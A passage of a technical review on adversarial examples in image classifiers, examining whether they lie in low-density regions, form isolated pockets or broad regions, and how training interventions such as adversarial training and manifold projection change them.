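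The densest point of a high-dimensional distribution can be very untypical. In a standard normal distribution with 3,072 dimensions, density is highest at the centre, at about e¹⁵³⁶ times the density at a typical sample, but almost every sample is about 55 away from the centre. A point near the centre would therefore have a very high density and still be unlike anything in the data. Uesato and colleagues' high-likelihood adversarial examples could be untypical in the same way, so their result refutes a claim about density but doesn't show that the images are typical.

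Density also depends on the coordinates in which one describes an image. Charline Le Lan and Laurent Dinh (2020) make this objection in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, and it would apply even if researchers knew the true distribution. Suppose the brightness x of a single pixel is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If a camera stores the square of the brightness, y = x², the density becomes

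p(y) = 1/(2x).

After the change of coordinates, a dark pixel with x = 0.1 has a density of 5, while a bright one with x = 0.9 has a density of 0.56. The pixels and their probabilities have not changed, but the dark pixel now appears to be in a denser region. These factors multiply across thousands of pixels, so a change of coordinates can reverse which of two images has the higher density.

The ratio of two densities at the same point does not depend on the choice of coordinates, because a change of coordinates multiplies both densities by the same factor. The ratio of an image's density among dog images to its density among cat images is therefore better defined than its density alone, and it is closer to what a classifier estimates.

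### Density and transfer between models

According to Song and colleagues, low density would explain why adversarial examples transfer between networks, because networks trained on the same data all get little training in the same regions. Zhu, Sun and Li develop the idea in *Rethinking Adversarial Transferability from a Data Distribution Perspective* (2022). They found that small random noise made several networks mislabel certain images, and that adversarial examples made from those images transferred unusually well. They suggest that these images lie in low-density regions where networks are poorly trained. In all their tests, attacks also transferred better when their direction was closer to the direction in which density falls.

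Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), in *It Is All About Data*, a survey of how training data affect robustness, summarise the finding as adversarial examples from low-density regions being more likely to transfer. This could mean that the original image was already rare before the attack, or that the perturbation moved a common image into a sparser region. Only the second supports a claim about adversarial directions.

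Zhu, Chen and colleagues studied this second effect with 5,000 ImageNet images in *Towards Understanding and Boosting Adversarial Transferability from a Distribution Perspective* (2022). They retrained a ResNet-50 so that its gradient approximated the direction in which the density of an image's class changes. Ordinary attacks on the original ResNet-50 fooled VGG19, another convolutional network, on 53.0% of images and a vision transformer on 3.8%. The same kind of attack on the retrained network raised these rates to 98.3% and 58.5%.

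The improvement is large, but falling density may not be its cause. The retraining also penalises large gradients, which makes the network smoother, as does the earlier method by Zhu, Sun and Li. Smoother networks may produce more transferable perturbations for reasons unrelated to density. Retraining with the gradient penalty alone would help separate these effects. Zhu and colleagues' evidence that their perturbations leave the data distribution is an "energy" score computed from a classifier's outputs, so it has the same problem as other feature-based measures.

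The perturbations in the experiment were also very long. Each pixel value could change by up to 16/255, which allows an L2 length of about 24 for an ImageNet image, over 100 times the length of a typical minimal perturbation. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the shortest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary.

The kind of density matters as well. If a classifier computed the true probability of class y for every image, Bayes' theorem would give its gradient as

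∇ log p(y | x) = ∇ log p(x | y) − ∇ log p(x).

The first term on the right depends on the density of images of class y, and the second on the density of images in general. An attack that moves against this gradient lowers the image's density under class y relative to its overall density. The overall density may fall, stay the same or rise.

When Zhu and colleagues used a targeted attack to move a picture of a tree frog towards the class "corn", the perturbation contained recognisable features of corn. They say such an attack moves the image into the distribution of the target class, so its density under the corn distribution should increase. This fits the view that adversarial directions carry class information at least as well as it fits the claim that adversarial examples lie in regions of lower density. In the two-feature example, a perturbation that crosses the empty gap also reaches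 the other class if it is long enough.

Transfer can also be explained without density. *A Geometric Perspective on the Transferability of Adversarial Directions* (2018) derives it from the geometry of decision boundaries and constructs directions that transfer with high probability, while noting that many other directions do not. Better transfer along directions of falling density is therefore consistent with the claim that adversarial examples lie in regions of lower density, but it does not rule out other explanations.

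### Purification

If low density caused the errors, moving an adversarial example back to a denser region should restore its correct label. Song and colleagues' defence, PixelDefend, tries this by replacing each pixel value in turn with the most probable value within 16 brightness levels of the original. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* notes that a single generative model both detects adversarial examples and repairs them.

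When attacks could change each pixel by up to 8 levels, PixelDefend raised an ordinary ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the strongest attack from 0% to 46%. Combining it with adversarial training raised accuracy to 70%, compared with 32% for the best defence without PixelDefend. But these attacks targeted only the classifier. When Athalye and colleagues attacked the classifier and the purifier together, accuracy without adversarial training fell to 9%, and PixelDefend added no robustness to an adversarially trained classifier.

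Diffusion models can also purify images. The defence adds random noise to the input and then uses the model to remove the noise, which should produce a realistic image without the perturbation. The defence's success would not prove that the adversarial example lay in a low-density region, because noise alone can hide a perturbation.

Suppose a perturbation has a length of 0.10 and the defence adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each pixel value. The noisy versions of the original and the adversarial example then come from two distributions whose centres are 0.4 standard deviations apart, and these distributions overlap by about 84%. Later steps therefore have to treat the two images almost alike, whether or not their densities differed. With a perturbation of length 1.74, the longest that a limit of 8 brightness levels allows on CIFAR-10, the overlap is only about 0.05%,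 so the defence depends much more on the denoising step.

Recent studies give some support to the idea that noise and smoothing matter more than restoring the original image. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that purification rarely reverses a perturbation. More often, it smooths or redirects the perturbation, which stabilizes the classifier's response without returning it to the response for the clean image.

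*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested a diffusion purifier, with and without masks estimated from each input, on images of web-shop pages of the kind that AI agents use. Under attacks that did not take the defence into account, accuracy was 87.5% with the masks and 84.2% without them, and the 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.7 to 9.2 percentage points. The paper attributes the robustness to the overall noise level, but with only 60 attacked pages, the masks could still have a moderate benefit.

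Stronger evaluation changes such results considerably. In the same study, accuracy with JPEG compression fell from 40.0% when the attacker did not know about the defense to 8.3% when the attacker did. With added Gaussian noise, it fell from 39.6% to 12.1%. The study also notes that attacks adapted to diffusion purification have shown it to be less robust than earlier work reported. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* adds that a common attack method works poorly against diffusion purifiers because it assumes that a purifier leaves images almost unchanged. A purifier may therefore survive this attack because the attack is weak.

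Density has received little direct attention in these evaluations. According to *Keep It Real* (2025), a study of purification by image compression, earlier work on diffusion purification had not explicitly examined whether the realism of the purified images contributes to robustness. Researchers could test this by comparing purifiers that add the same amount of noise but differ in how closely their outputs match the data distribution, with the attacker given full knowledge of each. If robustness increased as the match improved, that would be better evidence for the density claim than high accuracy for any single purifier.

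### Text and the form of the claim that survives

For text, perplexity takes the place of density. A language model assigns a probability to each word given the words before it, and perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities, so improbable strings have high perplexity. Some adversarial inputs are strings of unrelated word fragments, which a perplexity filter can often detect. Others are fluent sentences or ordinary messages with a few words replaced, and their perplexity can be normal. The early attacks on spam filters were of this second kind, since the altered messages stayed readable.

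Evidence from both images and text supports the claim that attacks that ignore density usually make an input less probable. It is still unclear whether they lower an image's density more than random noise of the same L2 length does, because the pixel-based experiment did not match the lengths and the feature-based ones measured the classifier's response. Adversarial examples do not always lie in regions of lower density, since attackers have found some that are more probable than the originals under the models meant to detect them.

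## Whether adversarial examples are isolated points or fill broad regions

Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial examples sit in tiny pockets among correctly labelled inputs. If so, a small random change to an adversarial example would usually restore the correct label. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy favoured the view that adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions, in which case many different perturbations of an image, and mixtures of them, should fool the model. As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* explains, they thought that the direction of a perturbation matters most and that adversarial examples lie in contiguous stretches along it.

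Random noise would seldom find adversarial examples even if they filled a broad region, so the fact that it seldom does is not evidence that they lie in isolated pockets. Suppose a flat boundary lies 0.1 from a CIFAR-10 image and the network mislabels everything beyond it. The mislabelled region is unbroken and extends without limit in 3,071 dimensions. Yet by Sutton and colleagues' bound, a random point from the ball of radius 0.5 around the image has less than a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of landing in that region.

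### Counting adversarial directions

One measure of breadth is the number of mutually perpendicular directions in which a perturbation of a given length succeeds. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, worked out the maximum for a network that is linear near the image. If the margin is m and the attacker's budget is ε, a step of length ε crosses a flat boundary when the cosine of its angle to the normal is at least m/ε. The squared cosines between the normal and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so the number of successful directions k satisfies

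k ≤ (ε/m)².

A budget of twice the margin allows four directions, and a budget of ten times the margin allows 100. Any mixture of these directions with positive weights, rescaled to length ε, also crosses the boundary, but the opposite of each direction leads away from it. On a flat boundary, the successful directions therefore form a cone, although researchers use the term "adversarial subspaces".

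Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST with perturbations of length 5. For a fully connected network, they found 44 adversarial directions per image on average, and over 200 for the most vulnerable images. Random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by these directions fooled the network 99% of the time. About 25 of the 44 directions also fooled a second, deeper network, as did 89% of the random perturbations. For a pair of convolutional networks, the average was 15 directions, 2 of which fooled both networks.

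Overlap between the adversarial regions of different networks would explain why adversarial examples transfer between them. In a test on MNIST, the decision boundary was on average 1.64 from the image along the adversarial direction, and the boundaries of two networks were only 0.32 apart. A perturbation that goes a little past one boundary will therefore often cross the other.

The count of 44 is probably too high. With a margin of 1.64, a flat boundary would allow only nine directions, and 44 would require a margin of 0.75. This comparison is inexact, because margins vary between images and the networks were not identical. Paiton and colleagues also point out that Tramèr and colleagues constructed perpendicular directions and then clipped the pixel values to the valid range, which changes the angles. When Paiton and colleagues repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions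 remained exactly perpendicular. The success of random mixtures is better evidence for a continuous region, because it does not depend on an exact count of dimensions.

### Boundary distances around CIFAR-10 images

Paiton and colleagues enforced the pixel limits during the search. They took 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, and looked for the shortest perturbation that changed each image's label, then the shortest one perpendicular to the first, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on. They stopped at 50 perturbations per image, and the search found all 50 for every image.

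The table, calculated from the accuracies in the paper, shows how many images changed label along three of these directions in an ordinarily trained network.

| Perturbation length | 1st direction | 5th direction | 10th direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 46% | 17% | 12% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 92% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For most images, the tenth direction therefore needs a perturbation of at most 0.25, far shorter than the 5.5 calculated earlier for random noise.

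Paiton and colleagues also examined the space between these directions. They drew 100 random directions in each subspace and used binary search to find the boundary along each one. As they added dimensions, the distance to the boundary grew smoothly but more slowly than the number of dimensions, and most of the growth came with the first few. In the 50-dimensional subspace of one image, the average distance was only 0.093. They conclude that the boundary stays close to natural images throughout large, continuous subspaces, which contradicts the idea that adversarial examples are isolated.

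A single flat boundary cannot produce this result if the search is exact. The first perturbation would follow the boundary's normal, and every direction perpendicular to it would run parallel to the boundary and so never cross it. Even flat boundaries with all nine other classes would give at most nine directions. Either the boundary bends, as the paper's separate curvature measurements indicate, or the search missed the shortest perturbations.

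The rule about squared cosines shows how large such a miss would have to be. Suppose the search finds the boundary at a distance of 0.1 in the first direction and 0.25 in each of the next nine. A single flat boundary fits these distances only if its margin is at most 0.064, so the first perturbation would have to be at least 56% longer than necessary. The search is greedy and fixes each direction before looking for the next, so its distances are only upper limits on the shortest possible ones.

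The average distances also exclude many of the random directions, because Paiton and colleagues reported a distance only if the boundary point was a valid image. This was true of at least 40% of directions for the ordinary network and 60% for an adversarially trained one. In the other directions, the boundary may be much farther away or absent. The results are therefore evidence for a broad set of adversarial directions, but not for a subspace in which every direction is adversarial.

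Distance to the boundary is also weak evidence about what lies beyond it. If adversarial examples formed densely scattered pockets, an image would still have a boundary nearby in many directions. The paper's two-dimensional slices are more informative. In most of them, the distance to the boundary changed smoothly between two adversarial directions, though in a few the boundary extended much farther out.

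The CIFAR-10 experiments covered two related designs, ResNet-50 and WideResNet-70-16, and the limit of 50 directions came from the computing budget. On MNIST, by contrast, the search found fewer than 30 directions for over 95% of test images, and most adversarial examples lay in thin regions between the decision boundary and the limits on pixel values. Most MNIST pixels are already close to black or white, which leaves an attacker little room.

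### Subspaces fixed in advance

An attacker may also succeed in a subspace chosen without looking at the image. SimBA, an attack that only queries the network, can fool ImageNet classifiers over 98.6% of the time by changing as few as 1,665 randomly chosen coordinates out of about 150,000. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2023) try to explain this result in *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*.

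They define the fooling rate of a subspace as the share of inputs in one class that an attacker can push across the boundary with a step of length ε within the subspace. Let a be the length of the boundary's unit normal after projection onto the subspace. For a flat boundary, the fooling rate is at least the share of inputs with a margin below aε. In a random k-dimensional subspace, a is about √(k/n), which matches the √(n/m) rule described earlier.

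For example, suppose the data follow a standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions and a flat boundary passes through the centre. A typical input has a length of 55. A perturbation of length 7.4 within a random 55-dimensional subspace can change the label of about 68% of the inputs on one side of the boundary.

Attackers do better with a subspace built from the gradients at many images. Dohmatob and colleagues prove that if the leading eigenvalues of the covariance of the gradient directions add up to 0.9, then for at least 87% of inputs, the gradient's projection onto the corresponding subspace is at least half as long as the gradient itself. This helps explain why universal perturbations work.

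Curved boundaries weaken the guarantee. If the gradient ∇f changes by at most L per unit of distance, the bound counts only inputs with an estimated margin below both aε/2 and a²‖∇f‖/(2L). At the rate of change that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measured for an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the second limit is at most 0.007. A typical margin is 0.1, so the theorem guarantees almost nothing there. Dohmatob and colleagues nevertheless report that their bounds were close to the actual fooling rates in their experiments. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) studies the same question experimentally by varying the number of random pixels or perpendicular vectors available to the attack.

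### Noise around an adversarial example

These measurements all start from the original image, whereas *Persistent Classification* starts from the adversarial example and measures how much noise it can withstand. A point's persistence is the largest standard deviation such that, when Gaussian noise of that standard deviation or less is added to every input number, the point keeps its class with probability at least 0.7. The 0.7 threshold is arbitrary, but nearby values gave similar results.

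Near a flat boundary, a point's persistence is about 1.9 times its distance to the boundary in any number of dimensions. An adversarial example just past the boundary therefore has low persistence even if the region it lies in is very large.

For VGG16, an ImageNet network, the average persistence was 0.0146 for natural images and 0.0011 for adversarial examples, a thirteenfold difference. These figures come only from goldfinch photographs and attacks on them targeting 28 other classes. For AlexNet, the averages were 0.0155 and 0.0049.

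The curvature of the decision boundary may explain part of the gap. Along the straight path from one goldfinch image to its adversarial example, persistence dropped sharply around the boundary. If the boundary were flat, persistence would fall to zero near it and then rise at the same rate on the other side. *Persistent Classification* infers that the boundary curves in favour of the natural class.

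This effect can be strong. Suppose the adversarial region is a ball of radius 10 in 3,072 dimensions, and an adversarial example lies 0.1 inside its surface. Its persistence is only about 0.024, compared with 0.19 at the same depth behind a flat boundary. The noise is almost entirely sideways, and because the ball's surface curves, sideways movement can take the point out of the ball.

The order reverses for small MNIST networks with a single layer and strong regularisation. In the most strongly regularised one, persistence averaged 1.92 for natural images and 12.22 for adversarial examples. The paper attributes this to the large perturbations that the attack needed, which averaged about 7.8 in length. If the boundary is flat, those persistence values place natural images about 1.0 from the boundary and adversarial examples about 6.4 beyond it. These distances add up to 7.4, close to the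 average perturbation length, so the attack apparently carried the images far past the boundary. The match is poorer for the networks with weaker regularisation. Persistence depends heavily on where an attack stops, so a fair comparison between networks would use adversarial examples at the same distance past the boundary.

He, Li and Song (2018), in *Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples*, measured the distance to the decision boundary in 1,000 random directions around CIFAR-10 images and in 784 around MNIST images. For adversarial examples from an attack that stops just past the boundary, a small step in nearly every direction restored the original class. If the boundary were flat, only about half of the directions would do so.

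A defence called region classification exploits this by taking a majority vote among the labels the network gives to random points in a small cube around the input. On ordinarily trained networks, it raised accuracy on these adversarial examples from 0% to 71% for CIFAR-10 and to 95% for MNIST. The pocket picture is therefore partly right, in that most of an adversarial example's close neighbours can have the correct label.

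Warren He and colleagues then built an attack, OptMargin, that looks for the shortest perturbation for which the network mislabels both the adversarial example and 19 points around it. On CIFAR-10, its perturbations were only 37% longer than those of the first attack, but region classification was now just 5% accurate. On MNIST, they were about twice as long, and accuracy fell to 1%. The adversarial region seems to be narrow where it comes closest to the image and to widen quickly from there. Even so, OptMargin's examples withstood less noise than natural images did.

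Paiton and colleagues object that in this study, too, clipping meant the directions were no longer perpendicular. This matters less here than for a count of dimensions, because the defence's accuracy does not depend on the directions being perpendicular.

### Broad in some directions and thin in others

A region can extend far in 50 directions and still have very low persistence, because noise spreads over every dimension. In CIFAR-10's input space, 50 directions account for only 1.6% of the noise's squared length on average.

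Suppose an adversarial region is a box, 1 unit wide in 50 directions and 0.01 wide in the other 3,022. An attacker can move half a unit from its centre along any of the 50 wide directions and stay inside. Gaussian noise added at the centre leaves the box if it exceeds 0.005 in any thin direction. The noise stays inside with probability at least 0.7 only if its standard deviation is at most 0.0013. If the box were 1 unit wide in every direction, this limit would be 0.13.

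Paiton and colleagues' results and the low persistence on VGG16 are therefore compatible, although they come from different networks and datasets. A direct test would be to measure the persistence of the adversarial examples found along the 50 directions, then repeat the measurement with noise confined to the 50-dimensional subspace. If the region is broad in those directions and thin elsewhere, confined noise should have to be much larger than unconfined noise to change the label.

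### The size of the boundary and of the class regions

Another approach is to estimate the decision boundary's surface volume, the high-dimensional counterpart of area, as Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) do in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*. For small ε, the points within ε of a smooth surface of area A fill a volume of about 2εA. They draw 100,000 random points near the training images, attack each one with the fast gradient sign method, and measure the share that change label within ε. This share is roughly proportional to the amount of boundary in the sampled region.

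The method could in principle reveal small pockets, because dividing the same mislabelled volume into balls of half the radius doubles the total surface. Burfitt and colleagues instead used the measure to study accuracy in networks trained with different rates of dropout, which switches off random units during training. In convolutional networks, the boundary volume near the training images was lowest at or just before the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. Fully connected networks showed a less consistent pattern.

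These measurements mostly describe noisy images. For the convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, the sampled points differed from a training image by up to 0.05 in each input value, so they typically lay 1.6 from it, about 16 times a typical margin. Many small pockets can also have the same total surface as one long, winding boundary, so the measurements don't distinguish them.

Salvatore and colleagues estimated the dimension of the whole set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to a class. The participation ratio described earlier was about 3,060 for a CIFAR-10 network, and it exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. A second method, based on each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 dimensions for the CIFAR-10 network, compared with 20 for natural images of one class.

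These numbers show that a class's inputs are spread out in almost every direction, but not that they form one connected region. Even a tiny pocket is 3,072-dimensional in the ordinary sense, because with continuous scores it must contain a small ball. Very many pockets scattered evenly through the input space would also have a participation ratio close to 3,072. One could test for a connected region by looking for paths between the samples along which the network stays confident.

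### Why extent and thinness do not measure density

The size of an adversarial region and its resistance to noise depend on the classifier, while density depends on the data. Retraining a network can move the decision boundary closer to an image and lower the image's persistence without changing its density under the data distribution.

The pocket conjecture describes adversarial examples as having low probability, which makes it easy to confuse low density with small volume. The probability that a test image falls in a region depends on both the region's volume and the density inside it. Halving a region's width in 3,000 directions divides its volume by 2³⁰⁰⁰, so test images may almost never land in a thin region even if the density there is high.

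High persistence does not imply high density either. In the most strongly regularised MNIST network, adversarial examples had over six times the persistence of real digits. They withstood more noise because they were farther from the decision boundary.

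## Whether changing the data or the training changes the directions

Measurements on a trained network often fit several explanations. A perturbation can point away from the data because training never constrained the network there, or because the network uses a faint feature in that direction to tell the classes apart. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers have changed the training data or procedure and then attacked the resulting networks.

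### What each explanation predicts

Where the score is close to linear, the length of the shortest adversarial perturbation is inversely proportional to the length of the gradient. Training that removed only the off-manifold part of the gradient would therefore lengthen this perturbation. Shamir and colleagues' measurements on CIFAR-10 imply an increase of about six times, from a typical length of 0.10 to about 0.6. According to the off-manifold explanation, this change should not reduce accuracy, because real images do not vary in the off-manifold directions. Even at the new length, the perturbation would change a typical pixel value by less than three brightness levels.

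The feature explanation predicts that removing faint features from the training data will make a network more robust but less accurate. In the earlier example with two features, removing the faint one lengthens the minimal perturbation at the mean of class A from 0.101 to 1, but raises the error rate from almost zero to 16%. A network may also start using other faint patterns in the remaining directions and stay vulnerable there. The geometric explanation does not help to decide whether an intervention changes the directions, because L2-minimal perturbations are perpendicular to a smooth boundary after any intervention.

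### Filling the space around the data

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested whether adversarial training can fill the space around the data, using an artificial dataset called PLANES. Its two classes lie on parallel square sheets, 20 units wide and 2 apart, in input spaces of increasing dimension. If the decision boundary were halfway between the sheets, no perturbation shorter than 1 would change the predicted class. They placed 450 training points on a regular grid and the test points at the centres of the grid squares, then trained networks on adversarial examples with perturbations of up to length 1.

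The networks still failed under perturbations shorter than 1, and the length needed to cause a failure fell as the codimension grew. The added dimensions have the same value at every training point, so they contain no class information. This is good evidence for the off-manifold explanation, at least on artificial data.

A nearest-neighbour classifier trained on the same points made no errors, but the layout of the data favoured it. If the grids on the two sheets line up, its boundary lies halfway between them, and no attack shorter than 1 can succeed. Without that alignment, the theorem in the same paper guarantees robustness only to attacks of length up to 0.75 at this sampling density. The test points were also the hardest possible for adversarial training, because each is about 1 away from the nearest training points, so a step straight off the sheet takes it outside every ball that the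 training was meant to secure.

Denser grids of 1,682 and 6,498 points made the adversarially trained networks more robust, especially in low codimension, but never as robust as the nearest-neighbour classifier with 450 points. On the densest grid, every point within 0.97 of a sheet is within 1 of a training point. If a network trained on that grid fails under a perturbation shorter than 0.97, it has misclassified a point within the distance of the training data that adversarial training was meant to cover, so sparse coverage cannot be the whole explanation.

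On MNIST, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also tested a nearest-neighbour classifier against an L-infinity attack aimed at an adversarially trained network. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, while the nearest-neighbour classifier kept 78%. They then attacked the nearest-neighbour classifier directly by moving each image away from its neighbours in the true class and towards those in other classes. This fooled the nearest-neighbour classifier but not the network, and the altered digits began to look like the class they were moved towards. The resemblance is partly a product of the attack, which always moves images towards real digits. Shorter perturbations in other directions may also fool the classifier.

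### Removing directions in which images hardly vary

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) intervened on real images in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds*. They call it "gradient leaking" when the gradient points mostly off the data manifold. They attribute it to small-scale features, such as texture, that vary little but help to predict the class. Their account therefore combines the off-manifold and feature explanations.

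Their method starts with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the training images vary along them. The method then keeps each image's components in the first d directions, replaces those in the next ten with random noise, and sets the rest to zero. The noise is ten times as strong as the original variation and unrelated to the label, so a network that relies on those directions makes errors during training. Unlike diffusion purification, the method does not alter test images.

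The table shows the results for DenseNet, a convolutional network, on CIFAR-10. TRADES is a form of adversarial training.

| Training | Test error | Gradient in top 300 directions | Gradient in top 800 directions | Mean perturbation length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 5.9% | 4% | 27% | 0.09 |
| Top 800 directions | 7.0% | 24% | 82% | 0.16 |
| Top 800 directions, plus noise | 8.8% | 46% | 99% | 0.21 |
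| Top 300 directions | 11.7% | 71% | 97% | 0.26 |
| Top 300 directions, plus noise | 16.5% | 94% | 99% | 0.31 |
| TRADES | 21.2% | 42% | 64% | 0.66 |

The off-manifold prediction can be calculated from the gradient columns, which give shares of squared length. If training removed only the gradient outside the top 800 directions, perturbations would lengthen by a factor of 1/√0.27, to about 0.17. The measured length was 0.21, and accuracy fell by three percentage points. For the top 300 directions, the same calculation gives a length of 0.45, but the measured length was 0.31 and the error rate nearly tripled. This would be expected if the network had lost informative directions and come to rely more on the rest. Some of the extra errors may instead have occurred because the network was trained on projected images but tested on complete ones.

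Networks were still quite vulnerable after the intervention. The network with 94% of its gradient in the top 300 directions still changed its label under perturbations with an average length of 0.31, or about 1.4 brightness levels per pixel value. A network trained with TRADES had only 42% of its gradient in those directions, but changing its label took perturbations more than twice as long on average.

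The length of the gradient helps explain this. Multiplying its average length by the square root of each share roughly gives the sizes of the parts inside and outside the top 300 directions. Projection and noise reduced the outside part from about 0.24 to 0.014 but left the inside part at 0.05 to 0.06. TRADES reduced both parts to less than 0.01. The comparison is rough because the loss gradient also depends on the network's confidence, but it suggests that adversarial training does more than remove off-manifold sensitivity.

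Li and colleagues do not compare their shares with those expected for a random direction. On CIFAR-10, a random direction would have 9.8% of its squared length in the top 300 directions and 26% in the top 800. The ordinary DenseNet's gradients had a smaller share than this in the top 300 directions, but not in the top 800. For four ordinarily trained ImageNet networks, the share in the top 400 directions was 1.1% to 2.1%, compared with only 0.27% for a random direction in 150,528 dimensions, so those gradients were disproportionately concentrated in the directions in which photographs vary most.

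Li and colleagues also tracked how much of the gradient lay in the top directions during training on CIFAR-10. This share was low before training, peaked after the first pass through the data and then fell. The network's design or initial weights can explain the low starting value, but the later fall must come from training. This rise and fall is hard to reconcile with the dimpled manifold model, in which the boundary moves close to the data early in training, but it fits Li and colleagues' suggestion that networks learn large-scale features first and faint ones later.

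The defence changes only the training images, so the standard attacks in this study could use the finished network's gradients directly, without having to get past a purifier. Even so, some of the attacks were too weak. When the researchers combined projection onto 300 directions with a different training loss, accuracy was 43.9% against a 10-step attack that changed each pixel value by at most 8 levels, but only 29.2% when the attack ran for 50 steps. An adversarially trained network with the same loss fell only from 54.2% to 51.1%. The 29.2% is therefore best read as an upper limit on the combined method's accuracy under attacks of this size.

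### Aligning gradients with the data

*Persistent Classification* describes a more direct intervention, which adds the direction of the gradient to the training objective. The researchers projected MNIST onto 28 principal components, so that the manifold was a known flat subspace, and trained networks with two hidden layers. To the usual loss they added a multiple of

‖g‖/‖g_T‖,

where g is the gradient of the loss and g_T is the part of it that lies in the subspace. The ratio is 1 when the gradient lies entirely in the subspace and grows as more of it points outside.

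The penalty turned the gradients towards the subspace, and adversarial training without the penalty turned them almost as much. The penalty made the networks slightly more robust than ordinary training did, while adversarial training made them much more robust. Combining the two helped further against the one-step fast gradient sign method but not against projected gradient descent, and the researchers decline to call the penalised networks robust to this stronger attack. They did not test an attack designed to defeat the penalty, although such an attack could only have reduced the penalty's small gain.

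This result counts against the idea that turning the gradient onto the manifold is enough, but the penalty is a flawed test of that idea. Training can lower the ratio by increasing the on-manifold part of the gradient instead of shrinking the off-manifold part. Suppose the on-manifold part has length 1 and the off-manifold part has length 7. Raising the on-manifold part to 7 lowers the ratio from 7.1 to 1.4, but it makes the whole gradient 40% longer and, for the same score, the shortest perturbation 29% shorter. The penalty also controls the gradient only at the training images, whereas projected gradient descent computes a new gradient at every step. A better test would penalise only the off-manifold part, throughout a small region around each image.

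Adversarially trained networks often have gradients that look meaningful to people, showing outlines of objects, while an ordinary network's gradients look like noise. Srinivas and Bordt (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, attribute this to off-manifold robustness, meaning that a network is more robust to changes off the data manifold than along it. They prove that such a network's gradients lie approximately on the manifold. They also find off-manifold robustness in networks trained with a gradient-length penalty, with random noise, or with adversarial examples.

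They also show that a Bayes-optimal classifier, which computes the true class probabilities, is robust off the manifold. This may follow from the earlier formula for such a classifier's gradient, which subtracts the gradient of the overall log density from that of one class. If all classes lie on one flat manifold and have the same random spread around it, moving off the manifold lowers both densities at the same rate. The off-manifold parts of the two gradients then cancel, leaving only the part along the manifold. The cancellation fails if each class has its own offset from the shared manifold, as in Haldar and colleagues' model. An ideal classifier would then use the offsets, and its gradients would point along them.

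Srinivas and Bordt distinguish weak, Bayes-aligned and excessive robustness, which differ in accuracy and in how meaningful the gradients look. TRADES may produce excessive robustness on CIFAR-10, since it greatly reduced sensitivity in the directions where images vary most and had the highest error rate in the table.

### Changing one suspected cause at a time

Li, Fan and colleagues (2020), in *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples*, tested other proposed causes in a series of controlled experiments. To test the linear explanation, they trained networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The amount of weight decay clearly affected how confident the networks were under attack, but the results for accuracy were inconclusive.

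A network's class probabilities normally have to add up to 1, so the network must raise one class's probability whenever it lowers another's. They then removed this requirement. The changed network was less confident under attack, and its accuracy was higher than the ordinary network's under weak attacks but lower under strong ones. Two new output layers, which removed both this requirement and the linear weights of the final layer, kept accuracy clearly higher under strong attacks.

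Researchers trained ten small networks on CIFAR-10 and removed every training image that all ten misclassified. A larger network trained on the remaining images was more accurate under attack and slightly less accurate on clean images. A control network, trained after removing the same number of images at random, did not gain as much. The number of pixels was the same throughout, so input dimension alone cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that networks form narrow bridges through uncertain regions to connect hard images to the rest of their class, but they describe the evidence as indirect.

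In another experiment, they trained networks on two to ten classes of MNIST digits. Robustness fell as the number of classes grew, even when the total number of training images stayed at 10,000. One reason is that adding classes can shorten the margin without moving any existing boundary.

All the results described here from *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* rely on the one-step fast gradient sign method. A new output layer can make the gradient at the original image less useful to the attacker without moving the decision boundary. The gains from the new layers therefore need to be confirmed with attacks that take many steps or do not use gradients.

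*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* reports that, in small artificial networks, changing how many features share a layer's dimensions changed robustness, and adversarial training changed how much the features overlapped. For ResNet18, it reports only the effect of adversarial training on overlap. Overlap could therefore be a cause of vulnerability in image networks, or adversarial training could reduce overlap and vulnerability separately. Reducing overlap in ResNet18 without adversarial training and then measuring robustness would help to determine which is true.

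### The boundary after adversarial training

Paiton and colleagues compared two ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10, one trained ordinarily and the other on adversarial examples with L2 perturbations of up to 0.5. They used the search described earlier, which finds successive perpendicular perturbations. The table, calculated from their accuracies, gives the share of correctly labelled images that changed label.

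| Perturbation length | Ordinary, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 1st direction | Adversarially trained, 5th direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 46% | 5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 28% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 60% | 28% |
| 2 | 100% | 97% | 85% |

Adversarial training raised the typical margin from about 0.1 to between 0.5 and 1. Most images were still vulnerable at twice the perturbation length used in training, and a perturbation of length 2 changes a typical pixel by only about 9 brightness levels. Perturbations became noticeable at around the 20th direction for the adversarially trained network and beyond the 50th for the ordinary one.

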